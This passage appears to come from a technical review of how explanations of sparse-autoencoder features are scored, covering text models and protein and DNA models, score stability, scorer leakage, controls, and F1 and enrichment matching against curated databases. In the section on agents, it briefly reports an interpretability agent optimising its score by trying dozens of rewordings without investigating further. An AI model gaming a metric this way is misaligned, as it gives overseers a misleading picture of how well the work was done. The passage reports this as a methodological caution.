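- the collection of text (the Pile, a mixed collection on which the SAEs were trained, or C4, Wikipedia or GitHub code);
- the draw, meaning which ten sequences came out of the feature's 100 strongest (five draws);
- the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini);
- the wording (the original explanation and three paraphrases).

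For reference, they also compared three SAE designs, because researchers use these scores to choose between designs. They used simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity scores. For purity, a scorer rates how clearly each text expresses the explanation's concept, and the score is high if the feature activates most strongly on the texts with high ratings. The table shows the percentage of variance that each choice accounts for, with Pythia first and Apertus second.

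| Score | Text collection | Draw | Explainer | Paraphrase | SAE design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 38 / 39 | 50 / 47 | 5 / 5 | 4 / 5 | 2 / 3 |
| Detection | 60 / 46 | 20 / 17 | 11 / 9 | 8 / 13 | 1 / 15 |
| Fuzzing | 48 / 29 | 11 / 8 | 11 / 6 | 29 / 57 | 0 / 0 |
| Purity | 24 / 23 | 63 / 62 | 7 / 9 | 7 / 5 | 0 / 1 |

The pipeline choices together far outweigh the SAE design in every row. (The paper's main text gives slightly different percentages, such as 59% instead of 50% for the draw in Pythia's simulation scores, but they lead to the same conclusion.) If a paper reports a better score for a new SAE using one collection of text and one draw, the improvement may therefore be due almost entirely to sampling.

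The shares in each row add up to about 100%, so they leave out real differences between features. To include these, van der Ben and colleagues use the intraclass correlation,

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between features, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance in one feature's score when the tester changes a single choice. The ICC is near 1 when features keep their scores and near 0 when a feature's score in one run gives almost no information about its score in the next. Across draws, the ICC was about zero for simulation in both models and only 0.18 and 0.07 for detection. The ten features with the best simulation scores in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as two random lists would.

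One Pythia feature responds to algebra. The explainer described it in nearly the same words in all five draws, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Checking that repeated explanations agree therefore can't replace repeating the score.

However, something other than chance probably accounts for part of the draw's large share. The average simulation score over 239 Pythia features was 0.52 in one draw and −0.12 in another. Independent random samples would move an average over that many features by only about 0.02. The five draws' averages are also almost the same in both models, and in the same order. Something about each draw must have affected all the features together. A shared random seed may have picked the same ranks from every feature's list of 100. A shift common to all features would lower the ICC but wouldn't reshuffle the top ten, so the unstable rankings are a firmer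 result than the ICC.

The test sets were also very small. Detection used ten activating and ten random sequences per feature, so a single changed answer moves the score by 0.05, about as much as the typical difference between features in the draw experiment. Larger test sets would make detection scores more stable.

The explainer's share may be small partly because Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini have similar abilities. A bigger gap in ability can matter a lot. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether text written from an explanation triggers the feature. For one layer of Gemma-2-9B, explanations by GPT-4o-mini succeeded 21% of the time, compared with 39% for GPT-5 and 40% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

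Rewording explanations had little effect on simulation scores (ICC 0.86 and 0.93) or detection scores, but a large effect on fuzzing scores (0.24 and 0.27). Gemini Flash both wrote and scored the paraphrases, which could have made the scores look too stable. When GPT-4o-mini wrote them instead, simulation and detection scores remained stable, but fuzzing scores still varied widely. In a side test, limiting explanations to ten words lowered simulation scores on Apertus and changed little on Pythia. Van der Ben and colleagues did not vary the scorer, but they cite earlier findings that smaller scorers give lower detection and fuzzing scores.

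They recommend checking stability before interpreting any difference between scores, by repeating the evaluation with several draws. They advise caution if the ICC is below 0.5 or the top features overlap less than twice as much as expected by chance. They also ask researchers to report the text collection, the sampling method, the number of draws, the explainer's name and version, and at least one measure of stability. They don't list the scorer, though for proteins it may matter more than any of these.

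### What carries over to proteins

The effect of small samples should carry over, because it is mostly arithmetic. Simon and Zou used about 38 proteins per feature. With that many, the score of an explanation whose true correlation is 0.72 would have a standard error of about 0.08, so their reported scores of 0.73 and 0.80 for two features are too close to rank. The median over 1,200 features is much steadier, because errors in individual features largely cancel.

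The choice of collection probably matters for proteins as well. Swiss-Prot over-represents well-studied organisms, while metagenomic collections contain many unnamed proteins, so a feature's strongest examples could come from different families in each. The collection also determines which features get a score at all. On Apertus, requiring ten activating examples removed 51% of the features. Simon and Zou's requirement of 20 strongly activating proteins similarly excludes features with too few examples.

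Paraphrasing an explanation could affect its score differently in biology. If the scorer receives database records, an explanation that uses a record's exact term is easier to match than one that describes the same enzymes in other words. A tester could measure this effect by replacing family names in the explanations with descriptions of the chemistry.

There is less reason to expect the particular percentages to carry over, or fuzzing's poor showing, which may owe something to the scorer.

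Passing the stability check would also be weak evidence that an explanation names the right protein family. Van der Ben and colleagues state that they study whether scores are consistent and leave open whether the scores measure the right thing. For example, a feature that fires only on tyrosine kinases could get a high, stable score for the explanation "protein kinases", because few randomly drawn proteins are other kinases. Drawing whole families at random, instead of single proteins, would at least vary the related proteins given to the scorer.

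### When the scorer already knows the protein

Simon and Zou gave Claude protein metadata, so it could match words in the explanation to words in the protein's record. Withholding the metadata may not prevent this, because some current models may be able to recover it from the protein sequence alone.

The best evidence for this comes from *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale* (Tu, 2026), which tests whether general-purpose language models have learned from protein sequences or only from writing about proteins. Papers repeatedly print the sequences of famous proteins, so a model could have learned those from either source. Tu therefore used 668 bacterial and archaeal proteins from 167 Pfam families of unknown function. None of these families has a solved structure or more than three papers, and none of the proteins has a close relative in UniProt.

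Tu cut each protein at five points and had the model generate the next ten residues after each cut, but scored only the first. The model then did the same with a shuffled copy of the protein. Shuffling keeps the same amino acids but randomizes their order, so a model that relies only on how common each amino acid is should do equally well on both.

Claude Fable 5.2 got 54% of the residues right on real proteins and 9% on shuffled ones, a gap of 45 percentage points. The gap was 27 points for Claude Opus 5.5 and below 3 for every GPT, Gemini and open-weight model. ProGen3-3B, the strongest open protein language model in the comparison, reached 32.5 points when given only the residues before the cut, as the other models were. ESM-2 reached 34.6 points when given the residues on both sides, as in its training.

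The latest Claude models also did better on larger families, as a protein language model does. They still predicted 56 proteins that had no earlier relative at 50% identity or more and were first made public in August 2026, after the models' training cutoff. It is therefore unlikely that they had just memorised the test proteins.

Tu did not study the scoring of explanations, so the connection is an inference. A scorer that has learned protein families might identify a glycogen synthase from its residues, recall what databases record about it, and compare that with the explanation. Simon and Zou's metadata allowed the same look-up, but this scorer could do it without metadata in the prompt.

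A scorer has to recognise glycogen synthases to apply the explanation "fires on glycogen synthases". Recognition becomes a problem when the scorer relies on it and ignores part of the explanation. If an explanation names both a protein family and a glycine-rich loop, a scorer that uses only the family could produce a score that is wrongly taken as evidence for the loop.

It is unknown how often this happens. Predicting the next residue is a different task from naming a protein's family, and Tu's proteins have no known function to recall. Recognition from sequence probably contributed little to Simon and Zou's result of 0.72, because their scorer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is older than any Claude model in Tu's results, and the oldest of those, Opus 4.5, had a gap of only 1.9 points. The risk extends to more models when the protein is well known, since Tu notes that most frontier models can recite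 the sequence of green fluorescent protein.

The same knowledge makes a sequence-only test more practical. Toolome's directory entry for Tu's test, *LLM-bioseq-probe*, lists the proteins, the models' replies and a command-line tool as public, so a tester could check a scorer before using it. Proteins of unknown function would also make good test material for explanations that describe a sequence pattern, because the scorer has no functional annotation to rely on.

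### Controls that separate the explanations from everything else

A single score can't show why the scorer succeeded. Each of these controls changes one part of the test, and the difference from the ordinary score indicates how much the scorer's success depended on that part.

| Control | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|
| Explanation from another feature | How much the score depends on what this explanation says |
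| No explanation | What the scorer can guess from the test proteins alone |
| Metadata withheld | How much the scorer gains from reading the annotations |
| Different model as scorer | How much depends on one model's knowledge or habits |
| Features from a randomly initialised model | How well explanations score when the protein model has learned nothing |
| Simple sequence-motif rule | Whether the explanation predicts better than a fixed pattern of letters |

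Suppose the scorer reaches a correlation of 0.72 with an explanation and 0.40 without one. Those correlations correspond to 52% and 16% of the variance, so the explanation adds about 36 percentage points. An unrelated explanation might score lower than none, because it misleads the scorer. Testing a kinase feature with an explanation about collagen shows only that the scorer uses the text. A stricter test is to use another kinase feature's explanation, which shows whether the score depends on any detail beyond "kinase".

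Withholding metadata works best when the scorer is also tested with a mismatched explanation. If the correct explanation beats the mismatched one only when the scorer has the metadata, the advantage probably comes from matching annotations. If the advantage persists without the metadata, the scorer either can apply the explanation to the sequence or recognises the proteins. Comparing scorers with different results on Tu's test would help to tell these apart, though a model that recognises proteins may also be better at finding motifs in them.

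A randomly initialised protein model has the same architecture as the trained model but has learned nothing from evolution. Its features could still have accurate explanations, such as "fires on tryptophan" for a feature that fires on every tryptophan. If such explanations scored highly, a high score would be poor evidence that the trained model has learned any biology, although the explanations of the trained model's features could still be true.

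The motif rule is a stronger baseline than it sounds. The P-loop pattern, for example, fixes three residues and allows two options for a fourth. If all twenty amino acids were equally common, the pattern would begin at a given position with probability $\tfrac{1}{20}\cdot\tfrac{1}{20}\cdot\tfrac{1}{20}\cdot\tfrac{2}{20} = 1/80{,}000$, so only about one in 200 proteins of 400 residues would contain it by chance. A one-line program that searches for the pattern would almost never be wrong on ten random silent proteins. If "ATP-binding proteins" predicts the feature no better than this program, the score doesn't support the claim about ATP.

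Blinding is an easier precaution. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), a comparison of SAE methods for text, fixes each explanation before the judge sees any test passages and doesn't tell the judge which SAE the feature came from. For proteins, the tester should also remove the feature's number, since published explanations could enter a scorer's training data.

Simon and Zou tested only one setup, so it is hard to say how much of their 0.72 is due to the explanations. Banerjee and colleagues used different models as explainer and scorer, but they fine-tuned the scorer on the neurons' activations, which replaced one possible source of leakage with another. The metadata control would be especially useful for Gujral and colleagues' explanations, which Claude based on annotations, according to MIT News.

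### Agents that test their own explanations

Some recent systems for text models have an agent write an explanation, try to disprove it and revise it. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026), the agent writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 matched texts that shouldn't, and runs them all through the model. It ranks competing explanations on seven measures, including detection, fuzzing and the size of the difference between the two sets of activations. It then revises the explanations where they scored worst.

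This test can expose an overly broad explanation that ordinary detection would miss. Because the agent starts from the explanation, some of its 12 texts may fit the explanation but not activate the feature. In one example, the original explanation described expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting, while the best explanation after revision was informal French in that setting. However, the test covers only the kinds of text the agent comes up with, and it misses activations outside the named class unless the matched texts happen to include them.

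Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that a refined explanation ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. These figures are less impressive than they look because, after four rounds, four refined explanations compete with one original. If all five were equally good, a refined one would rank first 80% of the time by chance. The refined versions resemble one another, which lowers that chance rate towards 50% by an unknown amount, so the examples are better evidence than the win rates.

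A related test has a language model write text from the explanation and checks how strongly the feature fires on it. To train their explainer, He and colleagues score each candidate explanation by the highest activation among several such texts. The default explanation for one Gemma feature described coding syntax and web development, and a text written from it produced no activation. Their explainer named the Dart programming language, and a text written from that explanation activated the feature more strongly than the recorded maximum.

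However, overly broad explanations can score well when only the highest activation counts. If a feature fires on 30% of the class its explanation names, the probability that at least one of five independent texts from that class activates it is $1 - 0.7^5 \approx 0.83$. The share of texts that activate the feature would be a better measure.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tests agent-written descriptions of neurons, rather than SAE features, in several ways in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open text model. Using only a description, a judge model predicted whether the neuron fires in a passage with 95% accuracy, but the comparison passages were random text, which contains few near misses. A model could also use the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. Like He and colleagues' maximum,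 this result shows that a description leads to at least one strong trigger, but gives little evidence of whether the neuron responds to everything else the description names.

Their simulation test is more unusual. They switch a neuron off, which damages the language model's predictions, and then put back activations predicted from the description. This undid 73% of the reversible damage in the range where neurons fire strongly. The measure gives more weight to errors that have a larger effect on the model's predictions, whereas a correlation weights every position equally.

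Explanations written by agents don't necessarily score higher than one-shot explanations. Parkhamchuk and Payne built an agent that could write test sentences and intervene on the model, and compared it with Delphi, EleutherAI's standard tool for one-shot explanations. On 27 features of Gemma-2-2B, the agent's explanations averaged 81.6% and Delphi's 83.8%. Explanations by human experts with a full set of tools averaged only 67.6%, although Parkhamchuk and Payne thought the experts' explanations were better.

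Part of the reason may be that the scorer, Claude Haiku 4.5, had trouble applying carefully worded explanations. In detection, Delphi's explanation "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5%, while a human explanation that also covered "thus far" and "to date" scored 59%. Weaker activations make up more than 98% of the total and are much noisier than the top examples, so an accurate explanation often needs qualifications. A stronger scorer might handle these qualifications, and using one to rescore the same explanations would show whether the human explanations scored low because of their content or because of Haiku.

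The agent also learned to optimise the score. On one feature, it tried 45 rewordings in a row without investigating further, for a gain of about 2%. A simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring result beat both the agent and Delphi. EleutherAI had warned in 2024 that simulation scoring could give high scores to broad explanations, so an agent that optimises such a score could make its explanations broader without making them more accurate.

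Some features are also easier to explain by what they do to the model's output than by what activates them. Parkhamchuk and Payne found that about 15% of the features they examined were of this kind, and that automated methods got them wrong. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that adds the name "John" in two unrelated settings, one about a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and the other about the Gospel of John. The name never appears in the automatic description of the neuron's activations, and making that description better at predicting activations would not necessarily fix the omission.

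The ESMC pipeline already uses part of this approach for proteins, as its agents revise their own explanations. *NeuronScope* (2026), which explains neurons in text models, also has agents split a compound explanation into parts and group these before refining each one. This step could suit proteins too. A feature that covers both collagen repeats and transmembrane helices could then get a separate score for each.

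No one seems to have tested protein features yet by having an agent write new inputs from an explanation. A language model can easily write a sentence in informal French, but writing a plausible new kinase is much harder. Tu found that the latest Claude models can write runs of correct residues, so they might be able to write plausible proteins for some families. Editing real proteins would be simpler. If a feature is explained as depending on the lysine in the P-loop, the agent could replace that lysine and run the protein through the model again. Cost is unlikely to prevent such tests. Parkhamchuk and Payne spent $0.39 to $1.70 per feature, which would come to roughly $6,400 to $28,000 for all 16,384 features in an ESMC dictionary.

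Tigges and colleagues' recovery test also seems to have no protein version. A tester could remove a feature from ESM-2, put back activations predicted from its explanation, and measure how much of the model's accuracy on masked residues returns. This would require predicting the activation at every residue, not just one number per protein.

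## Comparing features with curated annotations

Curated databases let researchers test a feature without a scorer. Swiss-Prot marks which residues of a protein lie in a kinase domain or bind zinc, so a program can measure how well these annotations match the residues where the feature fires. The program outputs a database label, such as "protein kinase domain", and a score for how well it fits. Many written explanations mean much the same as such a label, and for those the score is direct evidence of whether the explanation is correct.

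### From activations to an F1 score

Simon and Zou worked out a matching procedure that several later groups adapted. They turn each annotation into a yes or no for every residue. They do the same for each feature by applying a threshold to its rescaled activations, and they try thresholds of 0, 0.15, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. For each pair of a feature and a database concept they then compute

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{firing residues inside the concept}}{\text{all firing residues}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{domains with at least one firing residue}}{\text{all domains}}$$

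$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

"Domain" here means any stretch that carries the annotation. Precision is calculated over residues and recall over domains because features are often much narrower than annotations. Feature 7653, for example, fires on two conserved positions in tyrosine recombinases, enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. It never fires outside the annotated domain in the 45 recombinases of the test set. But the domain is hundreds of residues long, so the feature's recall is only 0.011 by residue, compared with 1.0 by domain.

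Suppose a database marks 100 domains of 50 residues each, or 5,000 residues in all. A feature fires on 200 residues, and 180 of them fall inside 90 of the domains. Its precision is 180/200, or 0.90. Its recall is 180/5,000, or 0.036, by residue and 90/100, or 0.90, by domain. The table compares this feature with another that also fires on 200 residues, 180 of them inside domains, but in only four domains.

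| Where the 180 correct firings fall | Precision | Residue recall | F1 by residue | Domain recall | F1 by domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two residues in each of 90 domains | 0.90 | 0.036 | 0.07 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| All of three domains and 30 residues of a fourth | 0.90 | 0.036 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

Unlike residue recall, domain recall distinguishes the feature that detects a site found in nearly the whole family from the one that detects four proteins. It is also close to feature recall as defined earlier, with annotated domains in place of whole sequences, so it is more useful than residue recall for finding over-broad explanations.

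Domain recall counts a domain as found if the feature fires on any residue in it. A feature that always fires on the same catalytic residue therefore gets the same score as one that fires on a different, meaningless position in each domain. Long domains are also easy to hit by chance. If a feature fired at random on 1% of residues, it would hit a 300-residue domain about 95% of the time ($1-0.99^{300}$) and a ten-residue motif about 10% of the time. Such a feature would normally have a low F1, because few of its firings would fall inside any one concept and its precision would be low. For common concepts, however, its precision would be higher. If 300-residue domains of one kind covered 30% of all residues, random firing would give a precision of 0.30, a recall of 0.95 and an F1 of 0.46.

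A match also depends on the activation threshold. Simon and Zou keep whichever of the five thresholds gives the highest F1 for the pair, so a match at 0.8 describes only the feature's strong activations. The same feature may fire weakly on many other proteins, so the explanation "fires on tyrosine recombinases" goes beyond what the match supports unless it includes the threshold.

Picking the best threshold and concept favours combinations that score well by chance, so the final score has to come from proteins that weren't used to pick them. Simon and Zou split 50,000 Swiss-Prot proteins, each under 1,024 residues, into two equal sets. They looked for feature-concept pairs with an F1 above 0.5 in one set and counted those that also exceeded 0.5 in the other.

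### How many features match Swiss-Prot

The comparison covered 433 Swiss-Prot concepts, including active sites, disulfide bonds, signal peptides, zinc fingers and many named domains. In the layer with the most matches, 2,548 of the 10,240 features matched a concept, and the matched features covered up to 143 concepts. These numbers come from the first version of the preprint. In the abstract of a revised version, Simon and Zou report thousands of features per layer and hundreds of concepts.

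Simon and Zou ran the same procedure on ESM-2's own neurons, which gave at most 46 matches per layer and 15 concepts. Each layer has only 320 neurons, so the gap is smaller as a share of candidates: in the best layers, about 14% of neurons and 25% of features had matches. The number of candidates less easily explains the gap in concepts, 143 against 15, though the SAE still had 32 times as many candidates for each one. The rescaling may also have reduced the neurons' matches. It mapped each neuron's lowest value to 0 and its highest to 1, and only values above the threshold counted as active, so a neuron that signals a zinc finger with a strongly negative value would not match. A set of 10,240 random directions in ESM-2's activity would have been a useful extra baseline, because it would have had as many candidates as the SAE.

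For another baseline, they shuffled the values inside each of ESM-2's weight matrices and trained new SAEs on the result. No feature matched a Swiss-Prot concept, but hundreds each matched a single type of amino acid. The Swiss-Prot matches therefore depend on what ESM-2 learned in training. Features can match an amino acid such as glycine without that training, because the shuffled model still receives the identity of each residue as input.

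The F1 threshold of 0.5 is lower than the 0.7 that Adams and colleagues set for family-specific features. A feature with perfect precision reaches 0.5 with a recall of only one third, so the count of 2,548 may include features that miss most of a family as well as features that cover almost all of it.

Most features have no match. Simon and Zou report that under 20% of features across layers have a Swiss-Prot label, so they turned to Claude's written explanations. (Their figure is somewhat below the 25% that 2,548 features would make, perhaps because the other layers have fewer.) One remedy is to search more databases, and *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features* uses more than 20 sources of annotation. Adding sources leaves fewer features without a label, but it also gives each feature more chances to match by luck.

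F1 scores from different papers are hard to compare because the score depends on how common the concept is in the test set. In *ProtSAE*, Liu, Lei and colleagues (2025) tested features against 15 Gene Ontology terms, using 5,000 proteins with each term and 5,000 unrelated ones. On such a set, a feature that fires on every protein has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. The same feature would score close to zero for a rare term across all of Swiss-Prot. ProtSAE also uses annotations during training to tie chosen features to chosen terms. Its higher scores therefore show that the training worked, but not that the protein model had organised its activity that way by itself.

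### Binding sites on human chromosome 14

Guan and colleagues applied the method to DNA. They trained an SAE with 8,192 features on the third layer of HyenaDNA, a small model of the human genome, and compared the features with JASPAR, a database of the short DNA patterns bound by transcription factors, the proteins that switch genes on and off. They took the JASPAR sites on chromosome 14, kept the more reliable ones, and labelled each nucleotide as inside or outside a site. They counted a feature as active when its activation exceeded 0.15.

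They plot precision, recall and F1 for the best features and describe precision as relatively high and recall as variable, both for features that match a single nucleotide and for features that match a transcription factor's binding sites. The matched factors include two zinc-finger factors and a MADS-box factor with a role in muscle development. The single-nucleotide matches are weak evidence of learning, for the same reason as the glycine features in the scrambled ESM-2. The binding-site matches are more interesting, because recognising a binding site requires several neighbouring letters.

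Guan and colleagues attribute the uneven recall to the complexity and redundancy of regulatory DNA. The direction in which the model reads may also contribute. HyenaDNA, like Evo 2, reads from left to right, so a feature can't recognise a site until the model has read most of it. If a feature needs eight nucleotides of a twelve-nucleotide site, it can fire on at most the last five, and its recall by nucleotide can't exceed 0.42 even if it finds every site. Measuring recall by site would remove this penalty.

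JASPAR marks sites on the genome where the sequence resembles a transcription factor's known pattern, but the factor binds only some of them in a living cell. A high F1 score therefore supports the explanation "fires on sequences that look like this factor's binding site", while "fires where this factor binds" would need experimental binding data. Guan and colleagues also do not describe confirming the best matches on separate DNA, so choosing the highest-scoring matches may have raised the reported scores somewhat.

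### Why enrichment is weaker evidence

Instead of F1, Gujral and colleagues used Gene Ontology enrichment to connect features with biology. An enrichment test starts with the proteins on which a feature fires and asks whether a term occurs among them more often than chance would predict. Say that $K$ of $N$ proteins carry the term, and that the feature fires on $n$ proteins, $k$ of which carry it. If the feature had picked its $n$ proteins at random, the probability of at least $k$ hits would be

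$$p = \sum_{j=k}^{\min(n,K)} \frac{\binom{K}{j}\binom{N-K}{n-j}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

MIT News reports that the SAE expands each protein's representation from roughly 480 numbers to about 20,000, and that its features most often encode protein family and certain functions, including several metabolic and biosynthetic processes.

A tiny $p$ indicates that an association is real, but is a poor measure of its size. Suppose that 1,000 of 50,000 proteins are kinases, and a feature fires on 60 proteins, 30 of which are kinases. By chance, 1.2 of the 60 would be kinases, so the feature has 25 times the expected number, and $p$ is below $10^{-34}$. But the feature does not fire on 970 of the 1,000 kinases. Its feature recall is 0.03, its precision 0.50 and its F1 about 0.06. The explanation "protein kinases" would be much too broad, and would also fail to cover half of the proteins on which the feature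 fires.

Gene Ontology's hierarchy can make this worse. Every protein with the term "protein kinase activity" also has the broader terms above it, such as "transferase activity". If 3,000 of the 50,000 proteins were transferases, the same 30 hits would still give a $p$ below $10^{-20}$, but recall would drop to 0.01. An explainer that receives a list of significant terms can pick a broad one, and the $p$-values would not show that its recall is low.

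Related proteins also inflate significance. The formula treats each protein as an independent draw, but if the 30 kinases are versions of one enzyme from 30 bacteria, they amount to little more than one observation. In *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026) avoid much of this inflation by clustering Swiss-Prot at 30% sequence identity and taking at most one protein from each cluster.

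Setlur and colleagues' results also show how much significance and F1 can differ in practice. Like Simon and Zou, they trained SAEs with 10,240 features on the smallest ESM-2. In the three layers they tabulate, between 42% and 68% of features significantly matched an InterPro annotation at the level of residues. At most a quarter of Simon and Zou's features met their requirement of an F1 above 0.5. Some of the gap arises because InterPro has far more entries than the 433 Swiss-Prot concepts, but Setlur and colleagues also caution that significance measures departure from chance, not predictive strength.

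Their test compares the real F1 with the F1 after shuffling the positions where the feature fires within each protein. The shuffle doesn't change proteins on which the feature never fires. So if the feature doesn't fire on half of a family, that half lowers the real and shuffled scores alike and barely affects the $p$-value. The test is good evidence that when the feature fires on a protein, it fires in the annotated part, but it is almost no evidence of how much of the family the feature covers.

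### Testing millions of pairs

With 10,240 features and 433 concepts, one layer gives about 4.4 million pairs. Even if no pair were truly related, about 220,000 would pass a cut-off of $p<0.05$ by chance. The Bonferroni correction, the crudest remedy, divides the cut-off by the number of tests, which here means requiring a $p$ below about $10^{-8}$. The kinase feature above passes this easily.

Setlur and colleagues use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false matches among those it accepts. It sorts the $m$ $p$-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $i$ for which

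$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{m}\,\alpha$$

and accepts the first $i$. With $\alpha = 0.05$, about one in twenty of the accepted matches may be false. Setlur and colleagues apply it to each layer and each type of annotation separately.

They shuffle each feature 100 times, so if the real arrangement counts as one of the 101, the smallest possible $p$ is 1/101. With 10,240 tests, the procedure accepts nothing at that value unless at least 2,028 features reach it. More than that number did in their test. But someone testing the same dictionary for a rare annotation, with perhaps 50 real matches, would find none of them significant without many more shuffles.

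Simon and Zou report no $p$-values for their matches and rely instead on the second set of proteins. A match that arises by chance in one set will usually fail in the other. But here too the random split doesn't account for homology, so a feature that fires only on one large group of near-identical transporters can match "transporter" in both sets.

Jedryszek, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1's trunk-diffusion boundary*, warn that choosing the best of many features can inflate scores for rare concepts. Simon and Zou include concepts with as few as 11 domains, and at that size each domain changes recall by nine percentage points. A tester can measure the inflation by shuffling a concept's labels among the proteins, repeating the whole search over features and thresholds, and recording the best F1. If the search often finds an F1 of 0.4 with shuffled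 labels, a score of 0.5 on the real labels is not impressive. Shuffling labels only for the feature that won the original search gives too low a baseline, because it doesn't account for choosing that feature from many.

### When the database lacks a label

Swiss-Prot's curators annotate what they have evidence for, and a residue without an annotation may be one they have not reached. A feature that correctly fires on such a residue can look like a false positive.

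Simon and Zou used this comparison to look for missing annotations. Feature 939 fires on a single conserved residue of the Nudix box. All but one of the proteins on which it fires strongly had the Swiss-Prot annotation, and InterPro lists a Nudix motif for the exception. Feature 436 fires across about 80 residues of peptidase S1, a family of protein-cutting enzymes. It led them to another missing label, which InterPro also confirms. They also studied a feature for glycosyltransferases. Few of the proteins on which it fires have annotated binding sites, so they used the annotated sites of one protein to suggest sites in the others. These suggestions still need to be tested experimentally.

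The two confirmed cases are good evidence that the features fired correctly. It is less clear that the features added anything, because InterPro already contained the annotations. Reviewers of the preprint on PREreview, a site for public peer review, asked why nobody had annotated the Nudix protein by the usual method of finding similar sequences with the search tool BLAST and comparing their annotations. They also asked whether TrEMBL, the automatically annotated part of UniProt, contained the label, and whether the glycosyltransferases were simply similar to one another.

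A few chosen cases also can't show how often an apparent false positive is correct. Jedryszek and colleagues measured that rate for a simpler property. They trained linear classifiers, called probes, to detect helices and strands from the internal activity of Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structures. The helix probe had an F1 of 0.41 against Swiss-Prot's labels and 0.85 against labels from DSSP, a program that assigns every residue to helix, strand or coil from the protein's structure. For strands, the scores were 0.33 and 0.83. Of the helix probe's apparent false positives under Swiss-Prot's labels, 90% were helices according to DSSP, compared with 36% of unannotated residues in general.

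These results are for probes, not SAE features, but missing labels affect any detector in the same way. If a database marks a share $c$ of the true sites, and the omissions are unrelated to the feature, measured precision is $c$ times true precision, while recall doesn't change. A feature with a true precision of 0.95 would have a measured precision of 0.38 if the database marked 40% of the true sites.

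Low precision with high recall can result from either missing labels or an explanation that is too narrow. Distinguishing the two requires a second source, such as another database, a solved structure or an experiment. A tester who assumes that every unlabeled firing is a missing label could excuse low precision in almost any feature.

Gaps in the database can also make a feature look better than it is, because they are rarely random. Curators and automatic tools first find the family members that resemble known ones, so distant members stay unlabelled longest. Suppose a family has 1,000 members and the database labels 600 of them. The feature fires on 540 of those 600, but on only 40 of the 400 more distant, unlabelled members. Its recall appears to be 540/600, or 0.90, and its precision 540/580, or 0.93. Its true recall is 580/1,000, or 0.58. An explanation that names the whole family looks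 excellent because most of the members the feature misses are unlabelled.

### Labels copied from relatives

Many database labels also lack support from experiments on the protein itself. A curator or a program often annotates a new protein because it resembles one whose function is known. The copied label is usually right, but it depends on sequence similarity, and so do the activations of a protein language model. A feature that fires on everything similar to one well-studied enzyme will agree with the labels even if some of these proteins have evolved a different function.

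Lu, Bau and Jin (2026), in *RumiFold*, show how well copying answers from similar proteins can score. They trained a general-purpose language model to fold proteins and answer questions about them, then tested it on questions with reference answers derived from Swiss-Prot. The model scored 66.2 out of 100 for overlap with the reference wording. Copying the answer of the most similar training protein scored 67.3, and a template answer scored 40.7. For proteins with less than 30% identity to anything in the training set, copying scored 42.5, only slightly above the template's 38.8, and the model scored 45.9. Most test proteins had a near-identical relative in the training set, so the overall score is a poor measure of performance on proteins without one.

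The same check would work for SAE features. A tester could label each protein by its closest annotated relative and compare that rule's F1 for the concept with the feature's F1 at several levels of sequence identity. Gene Ontology also records the type of evidence behind each annotation, so a tester can keep only those based on experiments. This would leave far fewer proteins, most from a few well-studied organisms, but any remaining agreement would be stronger evidence that the feature matches the concept.

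Experimental data that is not yet in any database provides an even stronger test. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* first matched features to annotations such as "kinase domain" or "ATP binding site". It then compared the matched features with data from deep mutational scanning, in which a laboratory makes thousands of variants of one protein and measures how well each works. Variants had lost more function when the mutation pushed a matched feature below its normal activation at more positions. Nobody had used the laboratory measurements to choose the features, so the matches were not just a product of the labels. The result is weaker evidence for any particular label, because a damaging mutation may disturb many features at once. Only a comparison with unmatched features would show whether the "ATP binding site" feature responds to damage at that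 site in particular.

### What a match says about the written explanation

If a feature's explanation is "fires on Nudix boxes" and its F1 with that annotation is 0.95, the central claim is well supported, at least for proteins like those in the database, because neither precision nor recall can be below 0.90. With an F1 of 0.6, the claim could be wrong because the feature often fires elsewhere or because it misses many Nudix boxes, so precision and recall should always appear next to the F1.

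Matching a feature to an annotation tests only the part of the explanation that the annotation expresses. Feature 7653 would have the same score whether its explanation was "tyrosine recombinases" or "two conserved residues in tyrosine recombinases", though the longer version gives far more detail about when the feature fires. The score also doesn't test claims about how strongly the feature activates or what the site does.

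Different features can also share a label. If the largest counts, 2,548 features and 143 concepts, come from the same layer, there are about 18 matched features per concept. For example, three features share the label for bacterial outer-membrane barrels. Feature 1503 matches it almost perfectly, with an F1 of 0.998. The other two, with F1 scores of 0.793 and 0.611, have high recall but also activate on other kinds of barrel. An explanation copied from this label would be right for feature 1503 but too narrow for the other two.

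A concept can also be split across several features. In Boltz-1, the best single SAE feature for strands had an F1 of 0.51, compared with 0.82 for a probe on the model's raw activity. A probe that combined all the SAE features recovered about 97% of the raw probe's F1 across concepts. Each feature can then have low recall for "strand" even though the dictionary as a whole represents strands well, and an explanation that labels one of these features "strand" is too broad.

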